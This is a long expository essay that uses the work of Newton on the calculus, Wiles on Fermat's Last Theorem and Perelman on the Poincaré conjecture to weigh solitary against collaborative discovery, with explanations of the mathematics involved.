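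Newton's own accounts of the dates conflict. In a letter to Wallis, also among the transcriptions of The Newton Project, he wrote that the plague kept him away in 1666 and that he had made his method of series general only in the preceding winter and spring. His late drafts put this a year earlier. But the interpolation of Wallis's table comes before the plague in every version, and Whiteside dates the creative period from the autumn of 1664 to October 1666. It began during term in Cambridge, with a pile of new books, and the isolation came in the middle. The isolation may have given him time to think, though we cannot know whether he would have thought less in Cambridge.

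Newton's Moon calculation has even less to do with the calculus. It needed only a formula for motion in a circle, which he had worked out in January 1665 by imagining a ball bouncing round inside the circle. The surviving calculation, on a sheet that Whiteside places around 1669, compares gravity at the Earth's surface with the outward push of the Moon's circular motion. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the ratio should be 60 × 60, or 3,600. Newton used far too small a value for the size of the Earth and got "4000 times and more." In 1718 he remembered that the two figures had agreed pretty nearly. Whiteside found nothing in Newton's papers to support the apple story.

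### The tract of October 1666

In October 1666 Newton gathered his results into a manuscript, which The Newton Project has transcribed. He wrote p and q for the speeds at which two quantities, x and y, increase. He later called such speeds "fluxions." His seventh proposition gives a method for finding the relation between p and q from an equation connecting x and y.

Take y = x³, which is simpler than his own example. In a tiny moment *o*, x grows to x + po and y grows to y + qo, so

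y + qo = (x + po)³ = x³ + 3x²po + 3xp²o² + p³o³.

Since y equals x³, the y and x³ terms cancel. Dividing the rest by *o* gives q = 3x²p + 3xp²o + p³o². Newton then dropped every term that still contained *o*, because *o* was infinitely small. This leaves q = 3x²p, so y grows 3x² times as fast as x.

The eighth proposition reverses the process, going from the speeds back to y. Newton wrote that if this could always be done, all problems whatever might be solved. For a single power of x, the rule is to raise the power by one and divide by the new power, which turns 3x² back into x³. When he had an awkward fraction or root, he expanded it into an infinite series and treated each term separately. One of his examples is the circle, which for radius 1 gives the same series he had found from Wallis's table, x − x³/6 − x⁵/40 − x⁷/112 and so on.

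He then connected this to areas. As an upright line sweeps to the right beneath a curve, the area behind it grows at a rate equal to the height of the curve at that point, so finding an area is the reverse of finding a speed. The tract uses these ideas to find tangents, curvature, areas and the lengths of curves. It also has a part called "Of Gravity", which opens with the balancing points of bodies.

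Earlier mathematicians had rules for the tangents of many curves and the areas of some. Newton found a single procedure that covered nearly all of them, along with its reverse and a way to continue when the reverse got stuck. He worked this out in about two years with no known collaborators, so it is as clear a case of a solitary breakthrough as any in the history of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* calls him the leading mathematician in the world by late 1666, though almost nobody could have known this at the time.

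### How the calculus got out

Newton showed some papers to Barrow but published nothing. In September 1668 Nicolaus Mercator, a German mathematician living in London, published a book containing the series for the hyperbola. John Collins, who corresponded with many mathematicians, sent Barrow a copy. Newton saw part of his own method in print and feared that Mercator would find the rest, so he hurriedly wrote a summary, *De analysi*. Barrow sent it to Collins in July 1669, and Collins passed on its results to Gregory, Sluse and several others in Britain and on the Continent, but Newton would not let anybody print it. Barrow also recommended Newton as his successor in the Cambridge chair because of *De analysi*.

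In 1671 Newton wrote a longer treatise, which he also failed to publish. He later explained that his paper on light and colors, printed in February 1672, had caused so many quarrels that he gave up his plan to publish the treatise for the sake of quiet.

Leibniz heard about the work through the same kind of channel. In 1676 Newton sent two letters for him to Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. The June letter contained the binomial theorem. The October letter described how Newton had found the theorem from Wallis's table, but it hid the basis of his calculus in a Latin sentence with its letters scrambled. The sentence described finding the fluxions from an equation involving any number of flowing quantities, and the reverse. Newton could later use it to prove what he had known in 1676, but nobody could learn the calculus from it.

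That same October, Leibniz visited London and copied parts of *De analysi* from Collins's manuscript. Whiteside and two leading Leibniz scholars concluded that he was interested only in the series and took nothing from the work's treatment of the calculus. He sent Newton an account of his own method in June 1677 and published it in 1684. Historians now regard the calculus as a multiple discovery.

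### Hooke, Halley and the *Principia*

Newton's theory of planetary motion took longer than the calculus and owed more to other people. By about 1669 he had worked out that the planets' outward "endeavour" from the Sun falls off with the square of the distance. This follows from the formula for circular motion and Johannes Kepler's third law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to the time the planet takes to complete it. But he still believed, like Descartes, that whirlpools of matter carry the planets round, and thought of an orbit as a balance between an outward push and an inward pull.

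In November 1679 Robert Hooke, the new secretary of the Royal Society, wrote to ask Newton what he thought of his idea that a planet would move in a straight line if left alone, and that an attraction towards the Sun continually bends its path. Newton replied that he had never heard of this hypothesis. In January Hooke added that the attraction weakens with the square of the distance. He couldn't prove that this produces the ellipses Kepler had described, and he asked Newton to work out the curve.

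Newton's decisive step was a theorem about areas. Suppose that a body moves in a straight line at constant speed past a fixed point S. The line joining it to S sweeps out equal areas in equal times, because the successive triangles have equal bases and the same height. A sudden tug straight towards S shifts the body's next position parallel to the line that joined it to S at the moment of the tug, which leaves the area of the next triangle unchanged. This is true however many tugs there are, and as they come closer together, the path approaches a smooth curve. So for any force directed at a fixed point, the area swept out measures the time elapsed. Newton used this to show that if a body moves in an ellipse under a force directed at one focus, the force must be inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

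Newton then put the calculation away and, as far as anyone knows, told nobody for nearly five years. Whiteside credits Hooke with reviving Newton's interest and directing him to the deviation from a straight line, which opened the way to the solution. Newton was furious when Hooke wanted acknowledgment, but admitted in a letter of 1686 that Hooke's letters "occasioned my finding the method of determining Figures."

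In January 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley, Hooke and the architect Christopher Wren discussed the same problem in London. Wren offered a book worth 40 shillings for a convincing proof within two months. Hooke said he had one and would keep it back until others had tried and failed, but he never produced it. In August Halley visited Cambridge and asked Newton what curve a planet would follow under such a force. Newton said at once that it was an ellipse and he had calculated it, but he couldn't find the paper. According to a memorandum by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, Newton's first attempt to redo the calculation failed because he had drawn the ellipse carelessly and confused two sets of lines.

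Newton sent Halley a short tract in November. Halley came back to Cambridge, got Newton to promise it to the Royal Society and encouraged him to continue, but did not contribute to the mathematics. Whiteside shows from Halley's own copy that Halley redrew one of the diagrams in a way that missed the point of the argument. For the next year and a half Newton did little else, and his notes on chemical experiments have a gap from May 1684 to April 1686, according to the University of Cambridge. When Hooke claimed a share of the credit, Newton threatened to leave out the third book, which applies the theory to the solar system. Halley calmed him down, saw the *Principia* through the press in 1687 and paid for the printing, on which he made a handsome profit by Whiteside's calculation.

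This episode gives the individualist view a good deal of support. Halley, Wren and Hooke all had the right law of force, but none of them could derive the orbits. *Stock and bulk in the latest Newton scholarship* criticizes the historian Niccolò Guicciardini for treating Newton as a problem-solver who answered his contemporaries' questions, without comparing his answers to theirs. The reviewer prefers Newton's biographer Richard Westfall, who kept comparing him with Hooke and the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens to find out what made him exceptional. That comparison favors Newton, but Guicciardini's picture of him answering other people's questions also fits, since Hooke asked the question in 1679 and Halley asked it again in 1684. Newton had the answer for nearly five years, and there is no sign he would have published it if nobody had asked.

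### What the delay cost

Other mathematicians waited a long time for Newton's calculus. *David Gregory's Methodus fluxionum* (Guicciardini, 2021) describes the first systematic account of it by someone other than Newton, a 1694 manuscript by Gregory. Newton's complete tract of October 1666 stayed in manuscript until the twentieth century, and he published no treatise on the calculus until 1704, twenty years after Leibniz's version appeared in print.

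In the introduction to his treatise, Newton said that he had found the method gradually in 1665 and 1666, which is more accurate than the legend. He took a review of the book in a Leipzig journal as an accusation of plagiarism, and his supporters made the same charge against Leibniz. Leibniz complained to the Royal Society, of which Newton was president, and the Society appointed a committee. The committee's 1712 report, which Newton wrote himself, found that he was the first inventor. He also anonymously reviewed the published collection of evidence.

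The committee was right that Newton was first, and modern historians agree, mainly because of the manuscripts. But it wrongly suggested that Leibniz had taken the calculus from him. In the first edition of the *Principia*, Newton wrote that Leibniz's method hardly differed from his own except in words and notation. In later drafts of that passage, he added that Leibniz had looked through Newton's letters in London and found the method soon afterward.

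The quarrel took up a lot of Newton's old age. One set of drafts to Des Maizeaux, written after Leibniz died in 1716, runs to about 24,600 words, and *History of the Method of Fluxions* runs to another 24,000. The dispute would have been much harder to start if Newton had let Collins print *De analysi* in 1669, or finished publishing the treatise of 1671. As far as anyone can tell, he came up with the main ideas of the calculus alone. But he relied on Barrow, Collins, Oldenburg and Halley to get his work to other people, and when he kept the essential part back, as he did with the scrambled sentence, the world learned it from Leibniz instead.

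## Andrew Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. When n is 2, there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer, wrote the claim in the margin of a book around 1637 and added that he had a marvelous proof, too long for the margin. Nobody has found that proof. By 1993, according to MacTutor's *Fermat's last theorem*, mathematicians had used computers to confirm the theorem for every n up to 4,000,000, but infinitely many values of n remained.

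Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. It had a serious gap, which he closed in September 1994. The narrator of the NOVA television documentary *The Proof* (1997) says he worked for seven years "in complete secrecy." Newton's isolation was partly an accident of the plague, but Wiles chose his and explained why. The published proof, Wiles (1995), *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, includes his dated history of the work. Much of the evidence is still his own recollection, but he wrote it down within months.

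### From Fermat's equation to a curve

The proof goes through elliptic curves, which are not ellipses. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x², with a cube of x on one side and a square of y on the other. One way to study it is to choose a prime and keep only the remainders after dividing by that prime. With the prime 5, for example, x and y can each be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a pair is a solution if both sides leave the same remainder. For this curve the counts are:

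| Prime | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Prime minus number of solutions | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Now take q and multiply it by (1 − qⁿ)²(1 − q¹¹ⁿ)² for every whole number n from 1 upward. The result begins

q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ − …

The multipliers of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2, which match the bottom row of the table, and the match continues for every prime. This series is a modular form, a kind of function with a great deal of symmetry. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches its counts in this way. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetries. This one has level 11, the lowest possible for the kind of form that matches elliptic curves.

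In the 1950s and 1960s, Yutaka Taniyama, Goro Shimura and André Weil developed the modularity conjecture, that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. At first it had no known connection to Fermat's Last Theorem.

One more fact about elliptic curves is necessary. A geometric rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third, and one point plays the part of zero. The p-division points are those that give zero when p copies are added together. The proof then has four steps, which Rognes (2016), in *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I*, sets out in much the same way:

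1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. (Earlier mathematicians had dealt with n = 3 and n = 4, and the remaining cases follow from these.) In the mid-1980s the German mathematician Gerhard Frey looked at the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Frey suspected that this curve would be too strange to be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre turned the suspicion into a precise conjecture, and Ken Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. If the curve were modular, its p-division points would have to come from a modular form of level 2. Roughly, this is because aᵖ, bᵖ and cᵖ are perfect pth powers, so the odd primes that divide them leave no trace in the p-division points. But there is no such form of level 2, so the curve is not modular.
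3. Wiles proved that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. Semistable means, roughly, that the curve degenerates only mildly when one passes to remainders, whatever the prime. Frey's curve is semistable.
4. The curve would therefore have to be both modular and not modular, so it doesn't exist, and neither does the solution a, b, c.

Ribet's step depended on a conversation. He told NOVA that he had been trying to extend a partial result when Barry Mazur, over a cappuccino, pointed out that Ribet's argument already covered the full case.

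### What Wiles proved, and with whose tools

An elliptic curve has nine 3-division points. Their coordinates are mostly irrational numbers, and the symmetries among such numbers shuffle the nine points. The symmetries also shuffle the 9-division points, the 27-division points and so on, in similar but more detailed patterns. If the patterns for all the powers of 3 together come from a modular form, the curve is modular.

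Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had shown that the pattern for the 3-division points comes from a modular form, as long as it doesn't break up into simpler pieces. Wiles planned to show that every suitable way of extending this pattern to higher powers of 3, known as a lift, also comes from one. Mazur had shown that a single ring, a system in which one can add and multiply, describes all the suitable lifts. Another ring, the Hecke ring, describes the lifts that come from modular forms. Wiles had to prove that the two rings are the same, which would mean that every suitable lift comes from a modular form.

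In the spring of 1991 Wiles found a test for this. If a number computed from one ring equals a number computed from the other, the rings also agree. Using a calculation by Haruzo Hida, he could then reduce the whole question to bounding the size of a Selmer group, which measures how much room there is for extra lifts. He considered the test the key breakthrough in the proof.

Some curves escaped because their 3-division points did break up. For these Wiles used what mathematicians call the 3–5 switch:

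- Suppose E is such a curve. If its 5-division points broke up as well, E could not be semistable, so they don't.
- Wiles finds a second curve whose 5-division points have the same pattern as those of E, but whose 3-division points are well behaved.
- The argument with the prime 3 shows that the second curve is modular, so its 5-division pattern comes from a modular form.
- E has the same 5-division pattern. Wiles runs the argument again with powers of 5, starting from that pattern, and concludes that E is modular too.

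The table lists the main things that Wiles took from others.

| Mathematicians | What they supplied |
|---|---|
| Taniyama, Shimura, Weil | The modularity conjecture |
| Frey, Serre, Ribet | The link from Fermat's equation to that conjecture |
| Langlands, Tunnell | The starting point with the prime 3 |
| Mazur | The ring of all lifts, and the construction behind the 3–5 switch |
| Hida | Results on families of modular forms, and the calculation that led to the Selmer group |
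| Victor Kolyvagin, Matthias Flach | A way to bound Selmer groups, which Wiles tried to extend and then dropped |
| Ehud de Shalit | A version of Hida's results that Wiles needed for the repair |

Wiles's own contributions were the plan of starting from the prime 3 and lifting, the test for comparing the rings, the 3–5 switch and the idea that repaired the proof. On the day of the announcement, Ribet told colleagues in an e-mail, which Shortliffe (1993) forwarded under the title *Fermat's last theorem*, that the method borrowed from "lots and lots of people". In *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Moreno (1995) calls Wiles the "principal architect" of a proof built on many people's ideas, which seems right. Without their ideas, he would have had no route from Fermat's Last Theorem to elliptic curves.

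But everyone else in the field had the same help available, and hardly anyone else was trying. The Abel Prize (2016) citation describes the modularity conjecture as widely believed at the time to be "completely inaccessible." Ribet told NOVA that he hadn't thought about trying to prove it, and John Coates, Wiles's doctoral supervisor, had not expected to see a proof in his lifetime. This is good evidence for the individualist account, though it is evidence of Wiles's unusual nerve and persistence as much as his unusual ability.

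### Seven years with one problem

Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten, when he found a book about it in his public library. As a researcher he put it aside, because the only available methods were 130 years old and he could have spent years on it for nothing. In the late summer of 1986 a friend told him about Ribet's result, and Wiles gave up his other research to work on the modularity conjecture. He said in the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat* that the problem was now respectable, since even partial results would be worthwhile mathematics.

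On their honeymoon, Wiles told his wife that he was working on Fermat, but he told hardly anyone else. He found that talking casually about Fermat attracted too much interest, and thought that "too many spectators" would destroy the concentration he needed. He said he had no fear of competition in the first several years, because he didn't think anybody had a real idea of how to prove the theorem.

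Wiles kept his aim secret, but he still used other people's work and even delegated some of his own. After several months of working with the prime 2, he realized that the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell let him use 3 instead. In the fall of 1989 he asked his student Ravi Ramakrishna to prove a piece of the theory he needed, and Ramakrishna finished in the fall of 1991. Wiles worked out the test of spring 1991 after reading a paper on commutative algebra and then a passage in another paper that connected his two numbers.

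At a conference in August 1991, Coates told Wiles about a new paper by Flach, one of Coates's students, that took a first step toward the bound Wiles needed. Wiles dropped the approach he had been trying, which used Iwasawa theory, and spent more than a year extending Flach's method. By the fall of 1992 he believed he had succeeded.

In January 1993 Wiles told his Princeton colleague Nick Katz about his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Katz was an expert on the kind of mathematics involved and could keep a secret. So that Katz could check the argument, they arranged for Wiles to present it in a graduate course with the uninformative title "Calculations on Elliptic Curves." The students did not know what the calculations were for, and within weeks Katz was the only one still attending. He found no mistakes. In May, a sentence in one of Mazur's papers gave Wiles the idea for the 3–5 switch, and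 he thought he had finished the proof.

Wiles announced the result in three lectures in Cambridge, England, on 21–23 June 1993, without mentioning Fermat in the title. Kevin Buzzard, then a second-year graduate student, recalls in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he found the first lecture incomprehensible and skipped the others to go on holiday. Experts had heard rumors and came to hear the conclusion, but few of them could have checked the details from a lecture.

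### The gap and the repair

Wiles sent a manuscript of about 200 pages to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six referees. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), Katz went through his part with the French mathematician Luc Illusie. Katz read line by line through July and August and e-mailed Wiles a question almost every day. Wiles usually had an answer, but late in August he gave one that didn't satisfy them, and by the end of September he knew the problem was real.

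The gap was in Wiles's extension of Flach's method. Kolyvagin had shown how to bound a Selmer group with an Euler system, a large family of linked elements, and Flach had built the first part of one. Wiles's construction of the rest was incomplete, so he had no bound on the Selmer group and could not prove that there were no extra lifts.

Wiles told almost nobody about the problem until 4 December, when he announced that the bound was not yet complete and that he expected to finish it soon. Mathematicians pressed him to release the manuscript so that they could try to fix it, but he kept it back. His friend Peter Sarnak urged him to find somebody to talk to, and in January 1994 Wiles brought in Richard Taylor, a former student. At the end of June 1994, *Professor puzzles near pinnacle of 'maths Everest'* (Pringle, 1994), in The Independent, still reported that Wiles was working on the puzzle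 alone.

Wiles and Taylor spent the first months of the year trying to repair the Euler system. They then tried a different argument with the prime 2, but by the end of August it had failed. Taylor was still not convinced that the Euler system was beyond repair, so in September Wiles took one last look at it, mainly to state precisely why it couldn't work. On the morning of 19 September he saw that he could rescue the approach he had abandoned in 1991.

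He had known since then that he could get the bound if a certain Hecke ring was a "complete intersection", which roughly means that it can be described with no more equations than unknowns. To prove this, he and Taylor allowed extra primes in the level of the modular forms, chosen to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by higher and higher powers of p. Each choice gave a new Hecke ring, and they glued these together into a much simpler ring, for which the property is easy to prove. The gluing needed a generalization of de Shalit's results, which de Shalit had explained to Wiles at the Cambridge conference in 1993.

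Wiles sent the new proof to three colleagues on 6 October, including Gerd Faltings, who soon simplified part of it. On 25 October, Rubin's *update on Fermat's Last Theorem* (1994) announced two manuscripts, a long one by Wiles and a short one by Taylor and Wiles that supplied the missing step. Rubin wrote that the new argument was significantly shorter and simpler than the old one because it no longer used the Euler system. The *Annals of Mathematics* published both papers in May 1995. In 2001 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor published a proof of the full modularity conjecture, which states that all elliptic curves with rational coefficients are modular. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how an AI system wrote out a version of the Fermat proof in Lean in 2026. Buzzard was 99.9% sure of the proof even before then.

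### Whether the secrecy helped

The best evidence that secrecy made the proof possible is Wiles's own testimony. He said that he loved every minute of the first seven years, and that doing mathematics in the "rather over-exposed way" that followed was not his style. His record fits this up to a point. He made the breakthrough of 1991 and found the 3–5 switch in private, then spent a miserable year in public view struggling to fix one step. But the comparison is poor, because by then he was stuck on the hardest remaining part and had a deadline of sorts. He also had his final idea during that year, while working with Taylor, so the exposure didn't prevent him from finding the solution.

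Someone who announced in 1986 that he was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem might also have met so much skepticism that he gave up. This seems plausible given how poor Ribet and Coates thought the chances were, but nobody tried it, so there is no way to check.

Openness would probably have exposed the gap sooner, but only if Wiles had circulated a detailed text. Katz knew what the graduate course was for and sat through all of it, yet he still missed the mistake. He found it only when he had a complete manuscript and two months to read it. If Wiles had circulated a detailed text in the fall of 1992, when he thought the bound was finished, his readers might have found the problem most of a year earlier.

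Even if someone had found the gap earlier, Wiles might not have closed it earlier. The repair uses extra primes of a special kind that he noticed only in the fall of 1992, while trying to extend Flach's method. If a colleague had talked him out of that method in 1991, he might not have come across them.

The history of the repair is better evidence for openness, because conversation gave Wiles help that he couldn't easily have done without. In 1991 he had looked for a way to carry out the gluing and failed. De Shalit gave him a crucial part of it at the first conference where Wiles spoke openly about the proof. In February 1994 Henri Darmon encouraged him to explain an older part of his argument. While lecturing on it at Princeton, Wiles switched to the special primes "almost unconsciously", which he later considered crucial. He wrote that he had ignored Darmon's advice at the time, but that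 it had surely influenced him. Taylor's stubbornness about the Euler system prompted Wiles to take a last look at it. All this happened within fifteen months of the Cambridge lectures, after nearly seven years in which such conversations could hardly have taken place.

Wiles's secrecy also held back other mathematicians. With his 1991 test, he could already show that infinitely many essentially different elliptic curves are modular, which mathematicians had previously known for only finitely many. This was a major theorem in its own right and did not depend on the flawed step, but he kept it to himself for two years. If he had published it, others could have started using his methods in 1991, and one of them might have helped him finish sooner, or finished first.

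## Grigori Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

In November 2002 Grigori Perelman, a 36-year-old researcher at the St Petersburg branch of the Steklov Mathematical Institute, posted a paper on arXiv, a free online archive where mathematicians share work before journal review. He posted two more in 2003. The three papers have no co-authors and total fewer than 70 pages. They contain a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open since 1904. Perelman seems to have worked even more alone than Wiles, but he was carrying out a plan that Richard Hamilton had developed over twenty years. Several teams then needed more than three years to check the proof and write it out in full.

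### The conjecture

On the surface of a ball, any loop of string can slide and shrink to a point. On the surface of a doughnut, a loop that goes round the ring can't. Among surfaces that are finite and have no edge, only the sphere lets every loop shrink. Henri Poincaré conjectured that the same holds one dimension up. If every loop in a finite three-dimensional manifold without an edge can shrink to a point, then the manifold is the 3-sphere, apart from stretching and bending. The 3-sphere consists of all points at a fixed distance from a center in four-dimensional space, just as an ordinary sphere does in three.

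Stephen Smale proved the analogous claim for spheres of dimension five or more in the 1960s, and Michael Freedman later proved it for dimension four. The "smooth" version for dimension four, which forbids creases, is a different problem, and Morrison (2026) reports in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI's AI disproved it in December 2026. The three-dimensional case attracted many wrong proofs, including a five-page one by M. J. Dunwoody from April 2002 that other mathematicians quickly found to be flawed (MathWorld, 2003).

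Thurston's much broader geometrization conjecture states that every such three-dimensional manifold can be cut, in a standard way, into pieces that each have one of eight uniform geometries. If every loop in the manifold shrinks to a point, the only possible geometry is that of the 3-sphere, so the Poincaré conjecture is a special case. Thurston proved his conjecture for Haken manifolds, which do not include the spaces Poincaré asked about.

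### Ricci flow

A manifold by itself is like a rubber sheet, with no fixed distances. A metric is a rule that supplies them, and the same manifold can have a lumpy metric or a very regular one. In 1982 Hamilton proposed starting with any metric and letting it change by a rule that evens out the curvature, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. If the metric became regular enough, one could recognize the manifold. His rule, the Ricci flow, is

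∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

where g is the metric, t is time and Ric(g) is the Ricci curvature. For each direction, Ricci curvature measures how strongly paths that set off side by side draw together, on average. Two ships that leave the equator heading due north will meet at the pole, so the curvature there is positive. Distances shrink in directions of positive Ricci curvature and grow in directions of negative curvature.

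The round 3-sphere is the basic example, which Kleiner and Lott give in *Notes on Perelman's papers*. If its radius is r, its metric is r² times the metric of a sphere of radius 1. The Ricci curvature of a round 3-sphere is always 2 times that unit metric, whatever the radius. The flow therefore changes r² at the rate −2 × 2 = −4, and a sphere that starts with radius r₀ has

r² = r₀² − 4t.

A sphere of radius 1 stays round as it shrinks, reaching radius ½ at t = 3/16 and vanishing at t = ¼.

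Hamilton proved in 1982 that something similar happens to any closed three-dimensional manifold (one that is finite and has no edge) whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere. The manifold shrinks to a point in finite time, becoming rounder as it shrinks, which shows that it was a 3-sphere or a closely related space. This would have settled the Poincaré conjecture if one could always start with positive Ricci curvature, but nobody knew how to arrange that.

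With other starting metrics, part of the manifold can break down before the rest. For example, two large round lumps may be joined by a thin tube, or neck, whose cross-section is an ordinary sphere. An ordinary sphere has half the Ricci curvature of a 3-sphere of the same radius, so its squared radius falls at the rate 2 instead of the 3-sphere's 4. A neck of radius 0.1 would close at about t = 0.005, while lumps of radius 1 would last until about t = 0.25 by themselves. When the neck closes, its curvature becomes infinite and the equation no longer makes sense there, which mathematicians call a singularity.

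In the 1990s Hamilton proposed surgery as a remedy. One cuts out the failing part of the neck, glues a rounded cap onto each of the two open ends and restarts the flow on what is left. This may break the manifold into separate pieces, but the break is easy to reverse by cutting a small ball out of each piece and joining the edges. If the pieces are all 3-spheres, the original was one too, because joining two 3-spheres in this way gives another 3-sphere.

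### Where Hamilton was stuck

Hamilton had to know what every singularity looked like, so that he could cut it out. His method was to magnify the manifold near the trouble more and more as the breakdown approached, which keeps the curvature in view at a manageable size, and to show that the magnified pictures settle down to a limit. He could then try to list the possible limits. By the mid-1990s he had got a long way with this. Cao and Zhu (2006), in *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*, explain what remained:

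- The pictures settle down only if the space doesn't collapse, meaning that it doesn't become extremely thin without being strongly curved. A sheet of paper rolled into a very narrow tube has no curvature by this standard, since one can unroll it without stretching, but a patch of it has far less area than its length suggests. Hamilton conjectured that this could not happen and could not prove it.
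- One of the possible limits was a "cigar" (a surface that looks like a tube closed at one end) multiplied by a line. Surgery could not remove it.
- Surgeries might come faster and faster and pile up at a single moment, after which the flow could not continue.

### What Perelman added

Perelman's first paper, Perelman (2002), *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, deals with collapse. He defined a quantity

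W = ∫ [τ(R + |∇f|²) + f − n] (4πτ)^(−n/2) e^(−f) dV

where n is the dimension, R is the total Ricci curvature at each point and f is a function that spreads a weight over the manifold. The last factors are the weight, which has to add up to 1. The number τ is a squared length and sets the scale at which W examines the space. Perelman let the metric follow the Ricci flow, and f and τ follow simple equations of their own. He calculated that W then changes at a rate equal to 2τ times the weighted total of a square. A square is never negative, so W can't decrease. He called it an entropy, because the entropy of physics can't decrease either.

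It follows that collapse is impossible in a finite time. Suppose that at some moment a ball of radius r has curvature of at most 1/r² but hardly any volume compared with r³. Put nearly all the weight on that ball and set τ = r². The ball has so little volume that the weight on it must be very dense to add up to 1, which makes f, and therefore W, a large negative number. Since W can't decrease over time, it could have been made at least as negative at the start. But the starting metric is fixed and smooth, which limits how negative W can be. Perelman wrote that this result removed "the major stumbling block" in Hamilton's approach. It also ruled out the cigar, which is too thin at its far end.

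Perelman then worked out the shape of the singular regions. He showed that wherever the curvature is high enough, the surroundings are nearly a standard neck, a cap that closes off a neck, or an entire closed piece of positive curvature. Part of the argument relied on the theory of spaces with sharp points, which he had learned from A. D. Aleksandrov and Yuri Burago in Leningrad. To rule out the curvature becoming infinite within a short distance, he used this theory to show that the space would have to end there like the tip of a cone. He then excluded the cone with a theorem of Hamilton's.

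In *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, Perelman (2003) constructed the surgery. He identified, by page and line number, an unjustified statement in Hamilton's argument that he was "unable to fix", so he took a different approach. He cut each neck where it was extremely narrow compared with the region he already understood, and made later cuts increasingly precise. This kept the errors from building up, so the surgeries could not accumulate.

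The proof of the Poincaré conjecture requires one more fact, that the whole manifold disappears after a finite time. Perelman proved this in a seven-page paper of July 2003, *Finite extinction time for the solutions to the Ricci flow on certain three-manifolds*. He considered soap-film-like disks that span loops in the manifold and showed that a certain area connected with them falls at a rate of at least 2π, apart from a correction that weakens with time. If the flow went on forever, the area would become negative, which is impossible. Within weeks, Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi gave another proof in *Estimates for the extinction time for the Ricci flow on certain 3-manifolds*, which answered a question Perelman had raised. Once everything has vanished, one can run the surgeries backward. Tao notes in *Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture* that a manifold in which every loop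 can be shrunk to a point breaks only into spheres, so the original manifold must have been a sphere.

### How alone he was

Perelman spent the fall of 1992 at the Courant Institute in New York, the spring of 1993 at Stony Brook and the next two years at Berkeley, then went home to St Petersburg. In a footnote on the first page of his 2002 paper, he wrote that he had lived partly on savings from those visits and thanked the people who had arranged them, without thanking anyone for mathematical help.

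Perelman had met Hamilton in America and asked him questions. Sylvia Nasar and David Gruber, who interviewed Perelman for The New Yorker's *Manifold Destiny* (2006), report that he later wrote to Hamilton about his idea, hoping to collaborate, but got no answer, so he worked alone. If this is right, his isolation was partly accidental, because unlike Wiles he had offered to share the problem with the person who knew most about it.

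We can't tell from this whether collaboration would have been quicker. Hamilton might have seen at once how to use the entropy, or he might have kept Perelman working along lines that had already failed. But it counts against the idea that Perelman succeeded because he wanted nobody else's ideas. He constantly drew on other people's published work. He found an earlier version of his entropy in the literature on string theory, a subject he said he had insufficient background in, and he used an inequality due to Leonard Gross to study W.

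His debt to Hamilton was much greater than any of these. Morgan and Tian, in *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*, list Hamilton's main results and describe them as the core of the arguments that Perelman used. Perelman wrote that he was carrying out "some details of Hamilton program." This was far too modest, but the plan was Hamilton's, as were the equation, the idea of surgery and many of the tools. Wiles also had help with his tools, but his strategy for reaching modularity was largely his own. Perelman supplied the part that had stopped everyone else, and no collaborator is known to have helped him with it. That part meets the definition of a solitary breakthrough better than Wiles's proof does, because Wiles needed Taylor for the repair.

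In April 2003 Perelman returned to the United States to lecture on the proof at MIT and Stony Brook, among other places, and took questions from specialists. MathWorld reported that month that mathematicians who knew the work thought a significant mistake would be hard to find, though checking the details would take months.

### Three years of checking

Checking Perelman's proof took a long time, mainly because his papers were brief. He often gave the idea of a proof and left the rest to the reader. He ended the first paper with a sketch of how to prove geometrization and promised the details later. In the second, he withdrew one claim from that sketch, which he said was unjustified but irrelevant to his other conclusions, and corrected his omission of one case. He deferred a theorem about collapsing manifolds to a separate paper, which he never published. That theorem is needed for geometrization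 but not for the Poincaré conjecture. Other mathematicians supplied proofs of it, including one in *Perelman's collapsing theorem for 3-manifolds* (2009).

Three pairs of mathematicians wrote out the argument:

| Authors | What they wrote | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Kleiner and John Lott | Notes on the first two papers, from June 2003 onward | More than 200 pages |
| Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu | A journal article of June 2006 on both conjectures | 328 pages |
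| John Morgan and Gang Tian | A book on the Poincaré conjecture, in manuscript by July 2006 | More than 500 pages |

Kleiner and Lott put their notes online as they wrote them, and thanked more than twenty people for corrections and discussions. They found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but his own methods could correct all of them, which had not been true of the problem in Wiles's first proof. Morgan and Tian said they had gone into such detail because there had been so many false proofs, and warned that experts might find parts of the book too detailed.

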